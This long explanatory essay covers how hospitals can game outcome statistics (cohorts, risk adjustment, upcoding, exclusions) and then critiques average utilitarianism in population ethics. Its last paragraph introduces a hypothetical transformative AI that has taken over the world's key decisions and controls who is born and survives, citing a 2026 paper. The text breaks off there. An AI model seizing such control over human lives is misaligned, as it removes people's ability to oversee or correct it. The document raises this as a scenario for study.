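People who arrive after the list closes are not counted, so the pain clinic could make anyone who came in March wait until it had finished treating its January patients. The list also becomes a poor guide to current need as its members age and people outside it fall ill. Starting a new cohort every year would help with both problems, but each one would give the clinic another chance to choose its patients and would add to the cost of tracing people who had left.

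### Counting everyone in an area

A health authority could instead count everyone in an area who has a particular condition, treated or not. Dranove and colleagues similarly studied all elderly heart-attack patients. A hospital can't remove a local patient from this group by refusing to treat her, and new patients join it as soon as they fall ill.

State graduation rates have some of the same protection. Moving a weak pupil to an alternative school may improve the first school's rate, but the state usually still counts the pupil at the new school, according to Education Week. Counting pupils who have left can also reveal inequality. When FFT Education Datalab included pupils who had left English schools' rolls, the gap in results between disadvantaged pupils and others grew from 25.6 to almost 27 percentage points, according to Tes' *Disadvantage gap widens when rolled pupils counted*.

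The disadvantage is that an area's results are a weaker measure of any one provider's performance. Suppose four hospitals each treat 50 of an area's 200 patients. If one hospital improves its care and saves two more lives, its own death rate falls by four percentage points, but the area's rate falls by only one. The other three hospitals share the credit without improving, so every hospital has less reason to improve. Area figures are therefore more useful for judging a whole health system, or for checking whether hospitals improved their own figures by turning people away and leaving them worse off.

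Officials can also change who lives in an area. A city that lets rents rise until poorer residents leave may see its average health improve, even if nobody becomes healthier. The count also depends on diagnosis, as it did for the general practice that tested more people for diabetes. Diagnosis matters less for serious heart attacks, because hospitals learn of most of them without screening.

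## Grading against expected outcomes: risk adjustment

A hospital can still refuse difficult patients before its patient list is closed. Risk adjustment addresses this directly by allowing for how sick the patients are when grading a hospital.

Cutler and colleagues describe how New York calculates the allowance for bypass surgery. The state records whether each patient has any of about 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. It then uses logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict each patient's risk of dying in hospital:

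p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 if the patient has a particular condition and 0 if not, and each b is a weight estimated from the records of who died. Adding up p for all of a hospital's or surgeon's patients gives the expected deaths, E. If O is the number who actually died,

risk-adjusted death rate = (O / E) × statewide death rate

The statewide death rate for bypass surgery in 2016 was 1.67%, according to Long Island Press' *Northwell Health Cardiac Surgery Programs Among New York's Best* (2019). A hospital with 12 deaths and 10 expected deaths would therefore have had a risk-adjusted rate of 2.0%.

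### When accepting a hard case costs nothing

The surgeon in the earlier example had 100 patients with a 2% risk each and was deciding whether to accept a woman with a 20% risk. Accepting her raises the average number of deaths from 2 to 2.2. If the model predicts a 20% risk for her, E also rises from 2 to 2.2, and the ratio stays at 1.

Now suppose she is frail in a way that the surgeon can see but the records omit, so the model predicts only 10%. On average, she adds 0.2 to the observed deaths but only 0.1 to E. The excess of 0.1 deaths makes little difference for one such patient, but it adds up over several.

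| Predicted risk of patients whose true risk is 20% | Average O/E after accepting one | Average O/E after accepting ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The surgeon therefore gains by refusing people who are sicker than their records suggest and by finding people who are healthier than their records suggest.

Even an accurate prediction doesn't quite make acceptance neutral, because O/E is itself an average. It averages each patient's true risk divided by their predicted risk, weighted by predicted risk. An excellent surgeon who loses half as many patients as the model predicts has a ratio of 0.5. If this surgeon accepts the woman, and her risk is exactly the predicted 20%, the ratio rises to about 0.55. To keep it at 0.5, the surgeon would have to halve her risk too. A poor surgeon with a ratio of 2 would improve it to 1.9 by accepting her.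 Accepting her is neutral for a surgeon whose ratio is 1, provided her predicted risk is accurate.

The state could avoid this complication by publishing the difference, O − E. Accepting a patient whose predicted risk is accurate would then leave any surgeon's expected score unchanged. But like other sums, the score also depends on how many patients the surgeon treats.

### How well the predictions hold up

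New York's model seems to adjust well for the risks the state records. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) describes Hannan's study of 44,918 bypass patients from 1990 to 1992. Among the 3,281 patients with a predicted risk of at least 7.5%, 15.9% died, compared with 2.0% of the others. After risk adjustment, the death rates were 2.94% and 3.02%, respectively. Half the hospitals had a lower adjusted rate for all their patients than for their low-risk patients alone, so refusing high-risk patients would not have improved those hospitals' rates.

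Englum and colleagues found much the same nationally when they divided 1,002 hospitals into five groups by the average predicted risk of their bypass patients. Only the group with the sickest patients clearly differed from the model's predictions, with 20% fewer deaths than expected. Either the model overestimates the risks of very ill patients, or the hospitals that accept them are unusually good.

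Ashwin Nathan and colleagues used angioplasty records from 2017 to simulate hospitals refusing their riskiest patients. They removed the 10% of each hospital's cases with the highest predicted risk and recalculated its adjusted death rate. The rate fell at 56.4% of the 1,565 hospitals and rose at 39%, according to DAIC's *Avoiding High-risk Cath Lab Procedures Does Not Necessarily Improve Hospital Scores* (2021), so no hospital could have counted on improving its rate by refusing these patients.

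These studies sort patients by their predicted risk. A surgeon who wanted a better score would instead look for patients whose true risk is lower than predicted. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 15%, but half have a true risk of 10% and half 20%, the model is right on average and would do well in all of these studies. But a surgeon who can tell the two halves apart, and accepts only the healthier one, gets a ratio of 0.67. The studies also include only people who had the procedure, so they can't show how accurately the model predicts risk for people whom doctors turned away.

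Still, adjustment can expose poor results that a surgeon hides by taking easy cases. Blackstone (2021), in *A tale of two cities surgeons*, recalls two bypass surgeons whose hospital was worried about public reporting. At first, one had about as many deaths as expected and the other had twice as many. By the third year, neither was accepting high-risk patients. The weaker surgeon's raw death rate had fallen by about half since the previous year, but it was more than three times the rate expected for such healthy patients.

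### Conditions missing from the model

Massachusetts is an example of how much a missing condition can matter. After the state began reporting angioplasty results in 2003, the share of angioplasty patients who were in cardiogenic shock fell from 2.28% to 1.29% in two years. In late 2005 the state added a variable called "compassionate use" to its risk-adjustment model. It covered patients who were in a coma, needed a machine to support their circulation, or were still receiving cardiopulmonary resuscitation when the procedure began.

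Over the next two years, only 96 of the 5,588 patients with shock or the most serious kind of heart attack met this definition. But 69.8% of those 96 died, compared with 4.5% of the others, and they accounted for more than a fifth of the deaths in the group. If a model gave one of these patients the same 4.5% risk as the rest, accepting the patient would add, on average, about 0.65 excess deaths to the cardiologist's record. The older model's error was presumably smaller, because it could adjust for other signs of illness.

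The share of patients in shock then rose to 1.7% in 2007. Shahian and colleagues take this as a sign that cardiologists had become more willing to treat such patients. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one state with no comparison group, and the share didn't return to its earlier level.

Adding every possible condition would make the model slow and expensive to use. A short model can predict almost as well as a long one overall but underestimate the risk of a few patients with rare, dangerous conditions. Officials must leave out of the model any condition the hospital caused. If a patient goes into shock because the hospital delayed treatment, counting the shock as a starting risk would reward the delay.

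### Recording more illness

Hospitals supply the records used to calculate their expected deaths, so they can improve their scores by exaggerating how ill their patients are, a practice known as *upcoding*. A surgeon with three deaths and two expected deaths among 100 patients has a ratio of 1.5. If the surgeon records lung disease in 20 of these patients, and this doubles their predicted risk from 2% to 4%, expected deaths rise to 2.4 and the ratio falls to 1.25, even though the patients and the number of deaths are the same.

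In 1995 Green and Wintfeld reported suspicious changes in New York's records from the first years of its programme.

| Share of bypass patients recorded with the condition | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable angina | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weak pumping by the heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

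Chassin and colleagues replied that the state had changed its definitions and corrected some under-recording from 1989, and that the figures later stabilised. Kidney failure can hardly have become seven times as common among these patients in two years, so most of that increase must have come from changes in how hospitals recorded it. We can't tell from this whether they were exaggerating in 1991 or had missed cases in 1989.

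Later checks found clearer problems. Shahian and colleagues report that Hannan found inflated risk factors and missing records of patients who had died. In Massachusetts, experts reviewed every claim of compassionate use and accepted only 91 of 128 (71%) in 2009, rising to 78% by 2014. Some rejected claims were probably honest mistakes, but all of them would have raised expected deaths if nobody had checked.

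Upcoding can also bring back the incentive to refuse patients who really are ill. Suppose 100 patients with lung disease have a 10% risk of death, and hospitals wrongly record the disease in another 100 patients whose risk is 2%. When the state next estimates its model, patients recorded as having lung disease have an average risk of 6%. A surgeon who accepts a patient who truly has the disease can then expect 0.04 more deaths than the model predicts.

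### Few patients, bad luck and distrust

Even with a perfect model and honest records, a surgeon can get a bad score by chance. An average surgeon whose 100 patients each have a 2% risk of dying has a 14% chance of losing at least four of them, for a ratio of 2 or more. For a surgeon with 400 such patients, the chance of a ratio that high is below 1%.

Good luck is just as hard to recognise. New York assessed more than 140 surgeons for 2013 to 2015, and only one had a significantly better result than average for bypass surgery alone, with no deaths in 259 operations, according to Innovate Long Island's *DOH*. At the 2016 statewide death rate, an average surgeon would have a 1.3% chance of matching this record, so about two of 140 average surgeons with that many patients would be expected to do so. The record may well reflect skill, but the number of deaths alone can't establish that.

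Surgeons with few patients have good reason to fear bad luck, but refusing the woman with a 20% risk would not protect them from it. If the model predicts her risk correctly, her death would raise the expected ratio from 1 to 1.36, and her survival would lower it to 0.91. But accepting her also raises E, so each death has a smaller effect on the ratio. As a result, the ratio's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies by chance, falls from 0.70 to 0.66.

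Officials can reduce the role of luck by combining several years of data or by grading hospitals instead of individuals. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons generally requires at least half the variation in a measure to reflect real differences between providers. This rule can leave many providers without a score, but the society prefers that to publishing unreliable scores.

Many doctors don't believe the model protects them. Shahian and colleagues report a survey by Narins and colleagues of New York cardiologists who performed angioplasty. Of those who replied, 85% thought risk models gave too little protection to doctors who took on high-risk procedures, and 88% thought upcoding or other gaming was going on. Even if these doctors were wrong about the model, and so had no real incentive to refuse high-risk patients, they might have refused them anyway.

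### New York stops counting patients in shock

In response to concerns that doctors were avoiding high-risk patients, New York excluded angioplasty patients in cardiogenic shock, who are among the riskiest, from its published figures. The exclusion began as a trial in 2006 and became permanent in 2008, according to Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY despite change* (2016). If fear of the ratings had been keeping doctors from treating these patients, their angioplasty rate should have risen relative to the rate among similar patients elsewhere.

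Two research teams tested this and reached different conclusions. McCabe and colleagues studied 45,977 heart-attack patients in shock from 2002 to 2012, about a quarter of them in New York (Healio, *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI*, 2016). *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) matched patients in New York with similar ones in Michigan, which had no public reporting.

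| Before and after the exclusion | New York | Comparison states |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of angioplasty (McCabe) | 28% higher | 9% higher |
| Risk of death in hospital (McCabe) | 24% lower | 9% lower |
| Share who had angioplasty (Bangalore) | 31.1% to 40.7% | 41.2% to 57.8% |

McCabe's results suggest that the exclusion led doctors to treat more patients. But in Bangalore's data, the share of patients who had angioplasty rose by 9.6 percentage points in New York and by 16.6 points in Michigan, so the gap between the states widened. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. McCabe's comparison group also included Michigan, New Jersey and California, so the choice of states doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. But Bangalore's matched sample contained only 2,126 patients, which leaves a wide margin of error.

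The fall in deaths that McCabe found is hard to attribute to angioplasty alone. Suppose that before the change, 40 of every 100 New York patients in shock had angioplasty and 40 died. Relative to the trend elsewhere, about eight more patients per 100 would have had angioplasty after the change, and six fewer would have died. To explain the whole fall, angioplasty would have had to save about three quarters of the additional patients. Doctors may also have started to record shock in milder cases, because those patients would no longer count. This would have lowered the death rate among patients with recorded shock without saving anyone, as in the Will Rogers phenomenon.

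Some patients in these studies may still have counted after the change. Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017) describes the exclusion as covering only refractory shock, which persists despite treatment.

A later exclusion made no clear difference. In 2010 New York stopped counting some angioplasty patients who were in a coma after their hearts had stopped. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) compared heart-attack patients with cardiac arrest in New York and several other states. Before the exclusion, New York's patients were 21% less likely to have angioplasty than those in the other states. Afterwards they were 18% less likely, a change small enough to be due to chance. Deaths didn't clearly fall faster in New York either.

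### Exclusion compared with better adjustment

Excluding the sickest patients from the figures keeps them from hurting anyone's score, so doctors don't have to trust a risk-adjustment model. But it also removes the credit for treating these patients well. Hannan found that New York's hospitals and doctors often had better ratios of observed to expected deaths for patients in shock than for others, so some would have looked worse without these patients. The public also learns less about the care of the sickest patients, and doctors have a reason to describe borderline cases as eligible for exclusion.

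Including or excluding patients in shock made little difference to most New York ratings between 2009 and 2013. Healio reports that the results correlated with those from the state's existing method at 0.99 for doctors' death rates and 0.92 for hospitals'. However, 10% to 15% of the doctors who stood out as unusually good or bad under one set of exclusions did not stand out under another. Resnic and Majithia, who commented on the study, thought this would do little to reassure cardiologists worried about their careers. They recommended that the state continue to collect and review every case but leave the most extreme emergencies out of its public reports.

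Massachusetts kept its most extreme cases in the figures and gave doctors an allowance for them. This seems the better approach when auditors can check the condition that qualifies a case for the allowance, because it protects doctors without hiding what happens to their patients. Excluding patients makes more sense when their survival depends very little on the quality of the procedure.

Machine-learning models could make adjustment more accurate by using laboratory results, scans and doctors' written notes, or by finding dangerous combinations of conditions that a simple regression misses. They would weaken the incentive to refuse patients only if they accounted for the warning signs that doctors notice, and a model could become somewhat more accurate overall without doing so. Using doctors' notes would also give hospitals more opportunities to exaggerate how sick their patients are. Doctors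 who distrust a calculation based on 40 conditions may trust one they can't follow even less. And no model can remove luck, because even if it correctly predicts a 20% risk of death for a group of patients, nobody can tell from that which of them will die.

### Combining risk adjustment with a fixed cohort

Without a fixed cohort, a hospital can still improve its risk-adjusted score by transferring patients out. Suppose it has 100 patients with a 10% risk of death each, and ten of them will die. It transfers out five whose condition has worsened, four of whom die elsewhere. If the hospital's figures cover only the remaining patients, it has six deaths against 9.5 expected, a ratio of 0.63. Risk adjustment doesn't correct for the transfers because the five patients looked no sicker than the others at the start. If all 100 patients stay in the figures, the ratio is 1.

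| Does this improve the hospital's score? | Fixed cohort without risk adjustment | Risk adjustment without a fixed cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a high-risk patient whose risk the model predicts correctly | Yes | No, on average, if the hospital performs as expected |
| Refusing a patient who is sicker than the records suggest | Yes | Yes |
| Losing a patient whose condition is getting worse | No | Yes |
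| Exaggerating patients' illnesses | No | Yes |

A health authority can combine risk adjustment with a fixed list of patients by listing a hospital's patients on a set date, predicting their risks from earlier records, and counting what happens to everyone on the list. The hospital then gains nothing if patients leave after that date, and gains less by refusing patients whose illnesses the records describe well. Before the list closes, it can still refuse people who look sicker than their records suggest. If no other hospital accepts them, their deaths will appear only in a count of everyone in the area with the disease.

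## Average utilitarianism and the question of who should exist

Counting everyone in an area who has a disease works because those people exist whatever any hospital does. When a decision affects who will be born, there is no fixed group to count. Comparing the possible results then requires a view about how the number of people matters.

Average utilitarianism, or averagism, ranks populations by their members' average welfare, and total utilitarianism, or totalism, ranks them by the sum. Both are claims about which outcomes are better, so someone could accept that a higher average would be better and still think it wrong to kill or coerce anybody to achieve it.

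*Population Ethics*, a survey of the main theories, reports very little support for averagism among moral philosophers. Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, describes a "near consensus" that averagism is absurd, but argues that we should accept the view. He notes that seemingly every theory in this field has implications that are hard to accept. If so, an objection to averagism has to show that its implications are worse than those of its rivals.

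### The attractions of averaging

Averagism's best-known advantage is that it avoids what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is the conclusion, implied by totalism, that for any population, however large and happy, some much bigger population of barely worthwhile lives would be better. Suppose one population has 10 billion people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100 each, and another has 2 trillion people with lives barely worth living, at level 1 each. The second has twice the total welfare, so totalism ranks it higher. Averagism ranks the first higher because its average is 100 rather than 1, and adding more people at level 1 to the second would not change this.

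Totalists often reply that people can't picture such large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still good for the person who has it. It is also unclear how far averagism avoids the problem. According to Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, averagism sometimes favours worse lives over better ones when totalism does not. Suppose 1,000 people already have bad lives, at level −10, and the choice is between adding 10 people at level 100 and adding 900 people at level 1. The 10 excellent lives would raise the average to −8.9 and the 900 barely worthwhile ones to −4.8, so averagism favours the 900. Totalism narrowly favours the 10.

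Averaging also fits how many people think about the future. Grill (2023) observes in *The Sum of Averages* that we hope the people born in 2100 will have good lives, but not that there will be many of them. A high total could come from a flourishing population or from a huge one whose members are barely getting by. A high average is a better guide to how people are doing, though it can hide great inequality.

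In an argument by the economist John Harsanyi, you choose between societies without knowing which member you will be, with an equal chance of being any of them. If you care only about yourself, you will choose the society with the highest average welfare, because that average is your expected welfare. When the societies are the same size, this society also has the highest total welfare.

The argument is harder to apply when the societies differ in population. Suppose society X would have 10 people at level 8, and society Y would have 100 people at level 5. If you are certain to exist in whichever society you choose, you should choose X, where your expected level is 8 rather than 5. But if you could be any of 100 possible people, 90 of whom would never exist in X, and non-existence counts as zero, then your expected level in X is only 0.8. You should then choose Y, which has the higher total.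 The argument therefore supports averagism only if it assumes that you will exist in either society, even though the choice between them determines how many people exist.

Averagists can reply that a person who never exists has no welfare, rather than a welfare of zero. In *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, Gustafsson and Spears (2023) say averagism is appealing partly because it doesn't need to compare existing with not existing. They also accept that people who might never exist have no well-defined expected welfare. This stops Harsanyi's argument from leading to totalism, but it doesn't justify assuming that the chooser is guaranteed a life. Without that guarantee, the chooser has no expected welfare to maximise, and the thought experiment gives no answer.

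### Averages over moments and over lives

The average can be taken over the people alive at a given moment or over everyone who ever lives. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka, 1982) shows that the two averages give very different results. Suppose A lives for 80 years at welfare level 8, a lifetime total of 640, and B would live for the same 80 years at level 3, a total of 240. Both lives would be good.

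| | Momentary average after year 40 | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|
| Both live for 80 years | 5.5 | 440 |
| Somebody kills B at 40 | 8 | 380 |
| B never exists | 8 | 640 |

Killing B at 40 raises the momentary average, which no longer includes B, but lowers the lifetime average, which still includes B with a lifetime welfare of only 120. As with a fixed cohort, people who leave early stay in the denominator. The case for preventing B's birth remains, since a person who never lives is not in the denominator.

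If we use momentary averages, we need some way to combine them across different times. If we add up the averages for all 80 years, the total is 440 if both live, 540 if somebody kills B, and 640 if B never exists. In Hurka's example, almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900, on a scale where the happiest people today reach 10. Adding up momentary averages favours the death of the person with 900.

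But this version has an advantage when everyone's prospects get worse. Hurka imagines that human lives have so far contained an average of 100,000 units each, and that a change in climate will reduce every future life to 90,000. These lives would still be wonderful, but they would lower the lifetime average, so lifetime averagism implies that it would be better for humanity to die out. Adding up momentary averages favours continuing, because years with nobody alive would add nothing to the total.

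Lifetime averaging can still favor killing in some cases. If B's remaining years would contain more bad than good, an earlier death would raise the lifetime average, although Grill thinks many people would agree that such a death could make things better. A more troubling case arises if B would have a child after 40 whose lifetime welfare was 100. The average for all three people would be about 327, but if B died at 40 and the child was never born, the average would be 380.

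Hurka also asks why we should average across people but add up across the years of a life. If we averaged within lives too, someone who had enjoyed 1,000 units a year and would now enjoy 900 should die to protect their own average. He finds it hard to see a difference between people and times that would justify using different methods. One possible answer is that more good years make a life better for the person living it, while adding people need not make anyone's life better. This answer seems reasonable, but it assumes that what matters is how things go for individuals, and several objections to averagism assume the same.

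### Good lives below the average

If B exists alongside A and lives for 80 years, A loses nothing and B has a good life, yet the lifetime average falls from 640 to 440. The objection rests on what Greaves calls the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding people with good lives, without affecting anyone else, can't make the world worse. She reports that many people are willing to reject the principle on reflection, but she finds it puzzling how such an addition could make things worse when the extra people are, if anything, glad to be alive.

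Averagists can appeal to the common view that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create more happy people. Grill makes a similar claim about future generations, that one more life at an unremarkable positive level adds no value. But Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that averaging doesn't capture this view, because an extra life that is even slightly better or worse than average makes the world better or worse. The intuition that creating happy people is neutral therefore gives us a reason to reject totalism, but not to accept averagism.

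Averagism also favours a world with one extremely happy person over a world of ten billion people who are almost as happy. Gustafsson and Spears point out that totalism has a similar problem, because a single person with enough welfare could outweigh any number of others. To outweigh ten billion people, though, that person would need more than ten billion times the welfare of each of them, whereas under averagism being very slightly happier is enough.

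Grill offers a better reply, which is that we may value large populations for their culture and diversity instead of their welfare. To test this, he suggests imagining that the extra people are exact copies of existing people. If the copies seem to add less value than new and different people would, welfare isn't the only thing we value. But someone who thinks a happy copy adds any value still disagrees with averagism.

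### Lives of suffering

Parfit's cases set in hell concern lives that are clearly bad. Suppose only one person exists, in constant agony at welfare level −100. If we create a million more people in agony at level −99, the average rises to almost −99. Averagism implies that this is an improvement, although the new people suffer terribly and the first person gains nothing. The objection rests on the premises that these lives are bad and that adding bad lives that help nobody can't make the world better.

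Gustafsson and Spears describe how an averagist could deny the first premise. A bad life is one below the neutral level, and the neutral level may seem to be the welfare of someone who doesn't exist. If people who don't exist have no welfare, there is no neutral level, and so no life is bad. Gustafsson and Spears don't themselves deny that lives can be bad.

This reply is consistent, but it doesn't make the result easier to accept. We can recognise a life of constant agony as bad from what happens in it, without comparing it with non-existence. Even if we stopped calling such lives "negative", we would still struggle to believe that creating a million of them had improved the world.

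The *sadistic conclusion*, which comes from the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, is the claim that adding people with bad lives is sometimes better than adding people with good ones. Tarsney and colleagues give an example with ten people at level 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, and adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. Averagism therefore implies that adding the miserable person is less bad than adding two people whose lives are worth living, though not that it is good.

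Averagists can point out that some rival theories have the same problem. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the results, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. The last column of the table uses a critical level of 5.

| People added to ten at level 10 | Average | Total | Total above the critical level |
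|---|---|---|---|
| One at −1 | 9 | 99 | 44 |
| Two at 1 | 8.5 | 102 | 42 |

The critical-level theory also favours adding the miserable person. Totalism doesn't, but it implies the repugnant conclusion. Greaves describes proofs that no theory can satisfy certain sets of principles, even though each principle seems compelling, so choosing a theory means deciding which intuition to give up. This is a fair defence of average utilitarianism against the sadistic conclusion, but it doesn't help with the cases set in hell, because totalism and critical-level theories with a positive critical level both imply that adding a million people in agony makes the world much worse.

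Another option is to stop averaging bad lives. Grill thinks averaging is appropriate only for future lives with positive welfare. He thinks we must value other lives differently, but leaves open how. If we averaged the good lives and added up the bad ones, a population of 99 people at level 50 and one at −10 would have a value of 50 − 10 = 40. With ten times as many people of each kind, the value would be 50 − 100 = −50. The population would go from good to bad just by growing, even though the proportion of happy people stayed the same. *Population Ethics* describes the same difficulty for theories that give less weight to each extra good life but full weight to each bad one.

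### Whether the long dead matter

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 500, and the average for everyone who has ever lived is 499. The child would raise the average. If archaeologists then discovered that the ancient Egyptians were happier than anyone thought, and this put the average at 501, the child would lower it. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit later used the example of Egypt. Its premise is that the welfare of people long dead, whom the decision can't affect, has no bearing on whether it would be good to have a child.

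An averagist can reject that premise and insist that the Egyptians' welfare is relevant. Gustafsson and Spears mention this reply, but it needs to explain why the Egyptians matter. Tarsney and colleagues accept that other people's welfare could sometimes be relevant. For example, someone who cares about equality might think it bad to create a person who would be much worse off than the rest of their community. But that person would live among the people they are compared with and have relationships with them, and the child has no such connection with the Egyptians.

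Averagists could instead leave the past out of the average, so that the discovery about Egypt would make no difference. But Hurka notes that some theories counting only future people and times bring back the case for killing people who are less happy than average. The past years that protected them in the lifetime average no longer count.

### Averaging when the future is uncertain

In practice, people rarely know who will exist. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, argues that this uncertainty leads averagists to an extreme form of selfishness. Solipsism is the hypothesis that only you exist. If it is true, the population is one, so a benefit to yourself raises the average by its full amount. If it is false, the average includes an enormous number of people and animals, so nothing you do can change it much.

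Tarsney imagines an averagist called Ava who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that solipsism is true and that, if it is false, the world contains 10¹⁸ beings with welfare. She can either give a thousand others 1,000 units of welfare each or take one unit for herself.

| Gain in average welfare | If others exist | If only Ava exists | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | About 10⁻¹² |
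| Taking one unit for herself | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | About 10⁻⁹ |

Helping the others almost certainly does a million times more good, but under average utilitarianism, taking the unit for herself has a thousand times the expected value. A totalist with the same beliefs would help the others, because a million units add the same amount to the total however many beings exist.

Besides averagism, the argument assumes that one in a billion is a reasonable probability for solipsism and that Ava should maximise expected value. Tarsney defends the probability by saying that we should give at least a 10% chance to being fundamentally wrong about the nature of reality, and at least a tenth of that, or 1%, to alternatives people have already thought of. He considers solipsism at most a few orders of magnitude less likely than those alternatives combined. He admits that these are guesses, but Ava should be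 selfish even if the chance of solipsism is only slightly above one in a trillion.

Telling Ava to ignore such tiny probabilities would not solve the problem, because averagism gives small populations extra weight even when they are fairly likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe will ever contain only 10²⁰ beings with welfare, and a 99% chance that it will contain 10⁵⁰. A benefit of a given size adds about 10²⁸ times as much to expected average welfare if it comes in the smaller universe, so an averagist should plan almost entirely for the less likely case.

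A different reply is that being alive is evidence that many people exist, because more people means more chances to be one of them. If this evidence counts in proportion to the number of people, it makes solipsism about 10¹⁸ times less likely relative to Ava's ordinary view of the world. That cancels the effect of dividing by 10¹⁸, so Ava should help the others. But the same reasoning strongly favours theories with infinitely many people, where no ordinary act would change the average.

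Averagists could also replace the rule about expected value. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Teruji Thomas to divide the expected total welfare by the expected number of people. This avoids the problem with solipsism but can favour an option that is certain to produce a lower average.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected total / expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 95 / 5 = 19 |
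| Second option | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 60 / 5 = 12 |

The second option has the higher average whichever way the coin lands, but the proposed rule favours the first.

Gustafsson and Spears have a simpler objection to averagists who maximise the expected average, which doesn't involve tiny probabilities or bad lives. In their example, Bob will certainly exist, while Ann will exist, at welfare level 1, only if a coin lands heads.

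| | Heads | Tails | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | (1 + 7) / 2 = 4 |
| Second option | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 |

Ann's prospects are the same under both options. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under the first and an even chance of 1 or 9 under the second, so the second is better for him. Maximising the expected average still favours the first, because Bob's best result under the second comes when Ann exists and so counts for only half as much.

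An averagist could instead calculate each person's expected welfare, assuming that they exist, and average the results. This gives 2.5 for the first option and 3 for the second, which is the right order. But Gustafsson and Spears show that this method can also favour an option whose average is lower whichever way the coin lands. Totalism avoids both problems. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) argues that principles that forbid choosing an option that is sure to be worse, combined with other assumptions, imply total utilitarianism. Its argument doesn't require comparing a person's life with non-existence, so averagists can't escape it by refusing to make that comparison.

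### Adding up the averages of generations

Grill tries to keep what is attractive about averaging without making ancient Egypt relevant. He proposes to average the lifetime welfare of everyone born in the same period, such as a year, and then add up these averages:

V = (average for people born in year 1) + (average for people born in year 2) + …

The happiness of the Egyptians then has no effect on whether a child born today improves the world. The sum also increases with each new generation that has good lives, so humanity in Hurka's example should continue, since each future life would contain 90,000 units.

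Grill assigns each life to its year of birth because other choices would bring back the case for early death. Suppose one person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90, and another born in the same year could live to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or die at 70 with 48. If both counted in every year they were alive, the yearly averages would sum to 80 × 70 = 5,600 if the second person lived to 80 and 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730 if that person died at 70, so the earlier death would count as an improvement. When each life counts only in its year of birth, the sum is 70 if the second person lives to 80 and 69 if that person dies at 70.

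A year without births would count as zero, even if many happy people were alive. To avoid this, Grill suggests giving each year the average for everyone born within 15 years of it.

Adding up averages brings back a form of the repugnant conclusion, as Hurka had pointed out for momentary averages. The sum is the same whether people live at level 1,000 for 5 million years or at level 1 for 5 billion years. Grill is willing to accept this because he thinks it is good for humanity to last a long time. For those who don't accept it, he suggests giving extra weight to high averages.

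Tarsney and colleagues doubt that the proposal solves the problem about Egypt. A woman in ancient Mexico could not have heard of the Egyptians of her time, yet their welfare would affect whether it was good for her to have a child. So would the welfare of people in a distant galaxy. It would even be unclear which of those people were her contemporaries, because in relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time.

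Their main counterexample involves three people, i, j and k, who exist whatever happens. In outcome A, j is born in the first period. In outcome B, j is born in the second period, and everyone's lifetime welfare is 1 lower than in A.

| | Born in the first period | Born in the second period | Sum of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | j at 21, k at 31 (average 26) | i at 11 (average 11) | 37 |
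| Outcome B | k at 30 (average 30) | i at 10, j at 20 (average 15) | 45 |

Everyone is worse off in B, but Grill's sum is higher. This is the Will Rogers phenomenon again, because moving j raises both groups' averages. The move alone would have raised the sum from 37 to 47, but each person's loss of 1 lowers it to 45. Ordinary averagism and totalism both rank A higher, with an average of 21 instead of 20 and a total of 63 instead of 60.

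One might object that a person born in a different period would be a different person. Then j would be two people, one in each outcome, and B would not be worse for everyone who could exist in both. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this would hardly make the result more acceptable, because Grill's view would still favour creating the worse-off of two possible people, even though this also made i and k worse off.

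This problem also matters in climate economics, where economists often add up average welfare or consumption over successive periods, partly for convenience. Adding up the averages of countries or species rather than generations would have the same fault whenever someone could belong to a different group. Averagism avoids the fault by putting everyone in one group, and totalism avoids it by treating each person as a separate group.

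## An AI that maximises average welfare and decides who exists

A formula for average welfare can do only limited harm while people use it to compare policies. It could do much more harm if an AI acted on it and controlled who was born and who survived. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a case in which a transformative AI, one that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, has taken over the world's most important decisions.

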